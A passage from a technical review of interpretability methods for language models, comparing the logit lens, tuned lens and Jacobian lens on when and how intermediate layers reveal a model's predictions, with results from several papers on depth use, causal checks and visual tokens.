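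The ratios still measure the depth at which the model's own output layer can read the prediction. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They wanted to know how close each hidden state is to a readable answer, and a trained map would do some of the remaining layers' processing. The depth at which the prediction becomes readable can differ from the depth at which the information first appears.

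The logit lens is also noisy in the early layers. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used it to treat every layer of 50 models as a separate language model. The median divergence between adjacent layers was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13, compared with a median of 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. A single layer often changes the decoded prediction more than switching to an unrelated model would. Kishino and colleagues warn that the readouts from shallow layers contain substantial noise.

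The choice of lens matters much less in some models. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, accuracy passes half of its final value at the ninth layer with the logit lens and at the eighth with the tuned lens. The tuned lens is still several percentage points more accurate at most layers below the top.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether decoding error explains why rare tokens converge later than common ones under the logit lens. The gap grows from 0.4 layers in Pythia 70M, which has 6 layers, to 7.0 in Pythia 1.4B, which has 24, or from about 7% of depth to 29%. The paper also trains tuned lenses for all five Pythia models in the comparison. With these, rare tokens still converge later in every model, and the gap is 0.73 to 1.25 times as large as with the logit lens.

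So the delay for rare tokens is not just a product of the logit lens. But this check only compares tokens within a model, so we can't use it to tell whether large models converge later than small ones overall. Finding out would require applying Hu and colleagues' criteria to tuned lenses across a model family.

### Common words come first

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* follows the tuned lens's top token through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses are among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early guesses differ from the model's final choice, rising to almost 100% for guesses outside the thousand most common tokens.

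The paper also measures the layer at which the model's final prediction first becomes the top-ranked token. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happens on average around layer 5 of 32 for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The order is the same for the layer at which the token reaches the top for the last time and stays there, so function words also settle earlier.

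A layer's default prediction can match the final one when the token is a function word, but this seldom happens with nouns. If a layer predicts "the" by default and the final prediction is also "the", the token counts as predicted early, even if the model has barely used the context.

Factual answers are a better test because a common word is rarely correct. In Pythia 6.9B, one-token answers first become the top prediction around layer 15. For three-token answers, this happens around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. This makes sense for an answer like "New York City", since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, the first token of a longer answer did not need more layers than a one-token answer.

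On multiple-choice questions, the valid options (A, B, C and D) move to the top of the ranking of predicted next tokens in roughly the first half of the network, and the later layers determine which one ranks highest. Identifying the valid options is the easier part of the task.

### Whether harder inputs use more layers

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate how hard an example is. They defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the lens's top-ranked answer stops changing. To check that prediction depth reflects difficulty, they used 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find when in training the model's answer to each example stopped changing, and compared the two measures.

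With the tuned lens, the model's predictions tended to settle at later layers on examples it had learned later in training. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 multiple-choice tasks, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two of them, reaching −0.340 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. An example counts as learned once the model's answer becomes stable, even if the answer is wrong. On the logic test LogiQA, the correlation was 0.498, although the model got only 21.4% of the questions right.

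Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that models use more depth on harder problems. They computed a depth score, which is the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A layer's importance here is how much skipping it affects later tokens. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or the number of facts a question required the model to combine.

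Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion using HellaSwag, GSM8K and the high-school math contest AIME. For Qwen2.5-32B, the KL ratios on the three are 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94. For their smallest base model, the ratios rise with difficulty (0.75, 0.82 and 0.86), which fits the conclusion less well. But the three tests also contain different kinds of text, so difficulty may not be the cause of the rise.

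Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, report the opposite for models that use tools to work through a task over several turns. In later turns, skipping a layer affected more of the layers above it, including much deeper ones. However, this may partly be because the text gets longer with every turn. Their measure takes the largest effect at any position, which tends to be higher when there are more positions.

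Much of this disagreement may come from comparing different things. The studies that find a link with difficulty compare single tokens, or single answers within one task, while those that find none mostly compare averages over whole solutions. Even a hard math solution consists largely of ordinary words, punctuation and numbers copied from the line above. If one token in twenty needed eight more layers than usual, the average would rise by only 0.4 layers, too little for these criteria to detect.

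The measures also differ, since Csordás and colleagues' depth score measures which layers affect later tokens, while prediction depth measures the layer at which the current prediction stops changing. A model could do about the same amount of processing for every token, as Liu and colleagues' even rotations suggest, and easy predictions could still reach the top of the ranking at earlier layers.

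Curth and colleagues designed a test that avoids the averaging. Each prompt is a short family story that ends just before a word such as "grandson", which the model must work out from a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. The length of the chain sets the difficulty, and the answer is one token. They ran the logit lens on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

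In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth. They think Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

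On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model's later training led it to expect a chat format, which they did not use. Scoring the layers by agreement with the final output would have hidden some of the intermediate layers' accuracy.

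They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, accuracy rose at later layers for longer chains than for shorter ones, most clearly in the larger models. When they made small updates to the attention layers, the depth at which answers became readable hardly depended on chain length. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training, while the lightly tuned models kept their language ability and their accuracy on longer chains. A general-purpose model may therefore have few layers available for harder problems, because it needs many of them for ordinary text.

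## Whether the decoded predictions reflect what the model computes

A lens can reproduce a model's final prediction by using features of the hidden state that the later layers ignore. Suppose a middle layer contains some information about the text's topic, and certain next words are common in texts on that topic. A tuned lens could learn this association from the model's outputs, even if the later layers don't use that information to predict those words. The lens would then have a low perplexity without reflecting how the model makes its prediction. One way to test for this is to change the hidden state and check whether the lens's prediction and the model's final output change together.

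### Erasing directions from the hidden state

Belrose and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. Both treat a feature as a direction $v$ in the hidden state. They erase a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with that component's average over a dataset, which removes only the part that varies with the text. Setting the component to zero would also remove the constant part. If the lens or the model depends on that constant as an offset, the resulting damage could be mistaken for a loss of information.

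They define the influence of a direction on a function $f$ as the average change in its output when they erase that direction:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ is the hidden state with $v$ erased. With the tuned lens as $f$, an optimizer uses 131,072 tokens of validation text to find the direction with the greatest influence. It then finds the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues call this procedure causal basis extraction. They then erase each direction from the model's hidden states at the same layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the final prediction changes.

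At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, so there was no sign that the translator had learned to use features that the model does not use. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because Belrose and colleagues erased each direction at every position in the text at once. The model's later layers move information between positions, whereas the lens decodes each position separately.

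Erasing a direction could still raise the probability of "dog" in the lens and lower it in the model. To compare the changes themselves, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M. One token at a time, they replaced the hidden state's components along these directions with components from a different, randomly chosen input. They then computed a weighted cosine similarity between the two changes:

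$$\frac{\sum_v w_v S_v R_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v S_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v R_v^2}}$$

Here $v$ is a vocabulary item, $S_v$ is the change in its log probability under the lens, and $R_v$ is the corresponding change in the model's final output, both measured relative to the weighted average change. The weights $w_v$ are the model's original probabilities, which keeps thousands of rare tokens from dominating the similarity. The similarity was higher at later layers, where less processing remains between the hidden state and the output. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

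These models are small, whereas the perplexity curves extend to models with 20 billion parameters. Causal basis extraction takes a lot of compute because it optimizes one direction after another, up to the full width of the hidden state, at every layer. In a deeper model, more layers separate the middle from the output, so a single affine map may be a worse guide to what those layers do. The search also ranks directions by their effect on the lens, so it could miss the ones that most affect the model's own output. The results are averages, so the lens could still be misleading on particular prompts.

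### Patterns that come from training the lens

A trained map can produce sensible-looking output from a vector that contains nothing meaningful. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to decode vectors from a small Pythia model's weight matrices into lists of tokens. They automatically scored how well the tokens in each list belonged together, then did the same for shuffled copies of the matrices. For one set of vectors from the attention layers, the logit lens scored 0.116 on the real weights and 0.070 on the shuffled ones, while the tuned lens scored 0.167 on the real weights and 0.116 on the shuffled ones. The tuned lens therefore scored as high on shuffled weights as the logit lens did on real ones, although the gap between real and shuffled weights was almost the same for both lenses.

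The same worry applies to the finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that common words lead the ranking in early layers. The training loss, KL divergence, weights each token by its probability, so the translators might work well only for common tokens. The paper tests this on Pythia 6.9B with new translators, trained with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. That gave "the" about as much weight as a token outside the hundred most common, but it remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. The paper also notes that every layer's translator has the same kind of loss, yet common words dominate only in the early layers.

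This makes it unlikely that common words lead just because the translators were trained on them more often. But translators could still output common words by default when they have little information, which would also happen mainly in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the offset. The offset is the same for every text, so that advantage can't come from anything the model has computed about a particular text.

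Always guessing "the", which makes up 4–5% of ordinary text, would probably match the model's final top token far less often than the tuned lens did after one layer in *A Geometric Perspective*, though other models may differ.

The logit lens can't settle whether decoded predictions reflect what the model computes, because its top predictions in early layers are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* attributes this to failed decoding, since most of the vocabulary consists of such tokens.

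The paper has better support for its account of multiple-choice questions, in which the model first gathers the valid options and then chooses between them. This support comes from activation patching, which doesn't use a lens. The paper took the hidden state from the answer position of a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question from MMLU, an exam with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the swap was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late layer.

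The tuned lens gives its own estimate of the transition, the first layer at which the valid options fill the top of the ranking. The two estimates agreed in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B. In that model, the lens ranked "neutral", which was not an option, among the top sentiment answers, and sometimes ranked a lowercase letter among the top MMLU answers. These near misses delayed the lens's estimate, so the disagreement may be due more to the strict definition of the transition than to the decoding. The agreement in the other three models supports the lens's predictions in the middle layers, but provides little evidence about the common words it predicts in the earliest layers.

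### Function vectors and visual tokens

Researchers can make a model perform a task by adding a function vector to its hidden state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built these vectors by averaging the hidden states from 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average from 15 prompts without any. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked, but the logit lens did not decode the answer from the model without the vector. At every layer, the lens ranked the correct token in its top ten for at most 10% of examples. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the function vector gave 88% accuracy, while the lens reached 5.6% at its best layer.

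Nadaf then tested whether translators would close these gaps, and 13 of the 14 counted in this part of the paper remained. However, these translators were much weaker than those of the tuned lens. Each used a diagonal matrix, which can stretch the dimensions of the hidden state but not mix them, so it couldn't perform even the rotation in the toy example above. It had about 8,000 parameters, compared with almost 17 million for a full translator of the same width. Nadaf also trained the translators to reproduce the final hidden state with the least squared error, not to match the final prediction. Squared error depends mostly on the dimensions that vary most, which may have little to do with the answer. The layers that received the largest corrections tended to become less readable. The full tuned lens might close more of the gaps.

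Nadaf's way of measuring the gaps also makes them look larger than they are. In the capitals example, the logit lens did best at layer 32, the model's last, where it gives the model's own output. So without the function vector, the model itself rarely had the answer's first token in its top ten, and the lens correctly showed this. The scoring criteria also differ, because the function vector succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens has to rank the answer's first token highly at a single position.

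A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the lenses miss information. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network to predict the answers from the hidden states and tested it on words that were not in its training data. A control network was trained on shuffled answers. When the task was to give the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens and the diagonal translators reached 8% accuracy, the trained network 91%, and the control 35%. Nadaf recovered the answer this way in five of the ten cases.

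The control mattered most for the colors of objects. The network scored 82–88% on these in all six models, but the control did at least as well, because a decoder that always lists the common colors will usually include the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have concluded that the hidden states contained the answers.

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) adapted language models to accept images by connecting them to vision encoders, which turn patches of an image into vectors. A small trained network converts these vectors into inputs for the language model, called visual tokens. They trained tuned lenses on the visual tokens of four such pairs of models, using about 1.15 million tokens from 2,000 images. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the lens's top five words related to the image patch. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens with at least one related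 word, averaged over layers.

| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens scored 1.8 points higher than the logit lens on one pair and lower on the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, it helped in the early layers but scored 31 to 44 points below the logit lens in the late ones. LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues propose, compares the visual token with stored hidden states from about three million image captions and returns the words whose states are most similar, rather than decoding a prediction.

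The comparison measures how well each method describes an image patch, which is not the tuned lens's purpose. Where one image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word but a poor description. The tuned lens is also at a disadvantage because its translators learn to match the model's final predictions, which may mean very little at the position of a visual token. Training on captions never penalizes the model for what it predicts there.

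### Intermediate steps and the Jacobian lens

The training target also limits the tuned lens on ordinary text. Suppose a model has to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. It might first work out "Tchaikovsky" and then "Russian". A translator is trained to match the final prediction, "Russian", so it doesn't learn to decode "Tchaikovsky" from a middle layer. Training instead pushes it to use anything in the hidden state that tends to go with "Russian", such as a general association with Russian ballet. The lens may then show the answer several layers before the model has derived it.

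*Verbalizable Representations* reports this behavior on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, where the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. As an alternative, the paper proposes the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For every layer, the method computes the effect of the hidden state at position $t$ on the final hidden state at the same position and all later ones, and averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

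$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \ge t}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{out}}^{(s)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}, \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\text{out}}^{(s)}$ is the final hidden state at position $s$, and the mean also runs over the prompts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. The matrix is not fitted to the model's predictions, so a feature that correlates with the answer gets weight only if changing it also changes the output. Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce now or later. They are not next-token predictions in the usual sense, so perplexity would be a poor measure of their quality.

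In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the Jacobian lens gave terms such as "arithmetic" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and then "seven". At the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word. A tuned lens would be trained to predict "edly" at every layer.

The paper also tested whether these directions affect the model's output. When Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to think of a sport and name it, its answer was "soccer". After the researchers swapped the hidden state's components along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, the answer became "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. Some success was to be expected, because the method builds its directions from effects on the output. The more informative result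 is that the same kind of swap worked in only 5% of trials when the researchers used the rest of each concept's representation, which accounts for about 93% of its variance.

In Sonnet 4.5, between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens begins to show intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly misses. From 62% to 92%, the logit lens shows them too, while the tuned lens's output still differs from both. In the last few layers, all three lenses predict the same next token. The paper therefore rates the logit lens above the tuned lens for studying internal steps, even though the tuned lens has lower perplexity.

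The paper also tests another lens, a linear predictor of upcoming words, which sometimes produces the answer at early layers as well. This suggests that the early answers come from the aim of predicting the output rather than from a quirk in how the researchers trained their translators. However, the developers of the Jacobian lens made this comparison, using tasks on which a decoder of the final prediction is bound to do badly.

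The Jacobian lens has only one direction per vocabulary item, so a word that spans several items, such as "blackmail", shows up only as "black". Some of its readouts make no sense to a human reader, and most readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack the kind of content the lens is meant to read or hold it in a form that the lens's averaged matrix can't convert. They also leave open how the results depend on model size.

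### When an earlier layer does better than the last

A prediction decoded from a middle layer can be more accurate than the model's final output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt showed this in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) with prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. Using the logit lens, they found that the wrong examples often reduced the accuracy of predictions from earlier layers less than that of the final prediction. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens, which let them include BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models on which the logit lens works poorly. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with wrong examples peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of all three models and fell to chance by the final layer.

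The translators are trained only to match the final output, so their training gives no direct reason for the early layers to be more accurate. The early layers probably hold an answer based on the question, which later layers adjust to fit the examples. Induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it, could make this adjustment. It is debatable whether the adjustment is a mistake, since following the examples may be the intended response to the prompt.

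Belrose and colleagues expected other misleading inputs to detectably change the sequence of decoded predictions too. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer. A detector using the tuned lens and trained only on normal prompts separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five tasks. It did less well on most tasks with the logit lens. But a standard method that measures how unusual a middle layer's hidden state is, without decoding it, matched the tuned lens on those five tasks and beat it on two others. Successful detection is therefore weak evidence that the decoded predictions reflect what the model computes.

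*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* found that, on artificial sequences, readouts from middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. The last layers may pull the prediction back toward the patterns of ordinary text. The lens could also contribute. If the final output is overconfident, a less confident readout from a middle layer can have a lower KL divergence without containing any more information about the process that generated the sequence.
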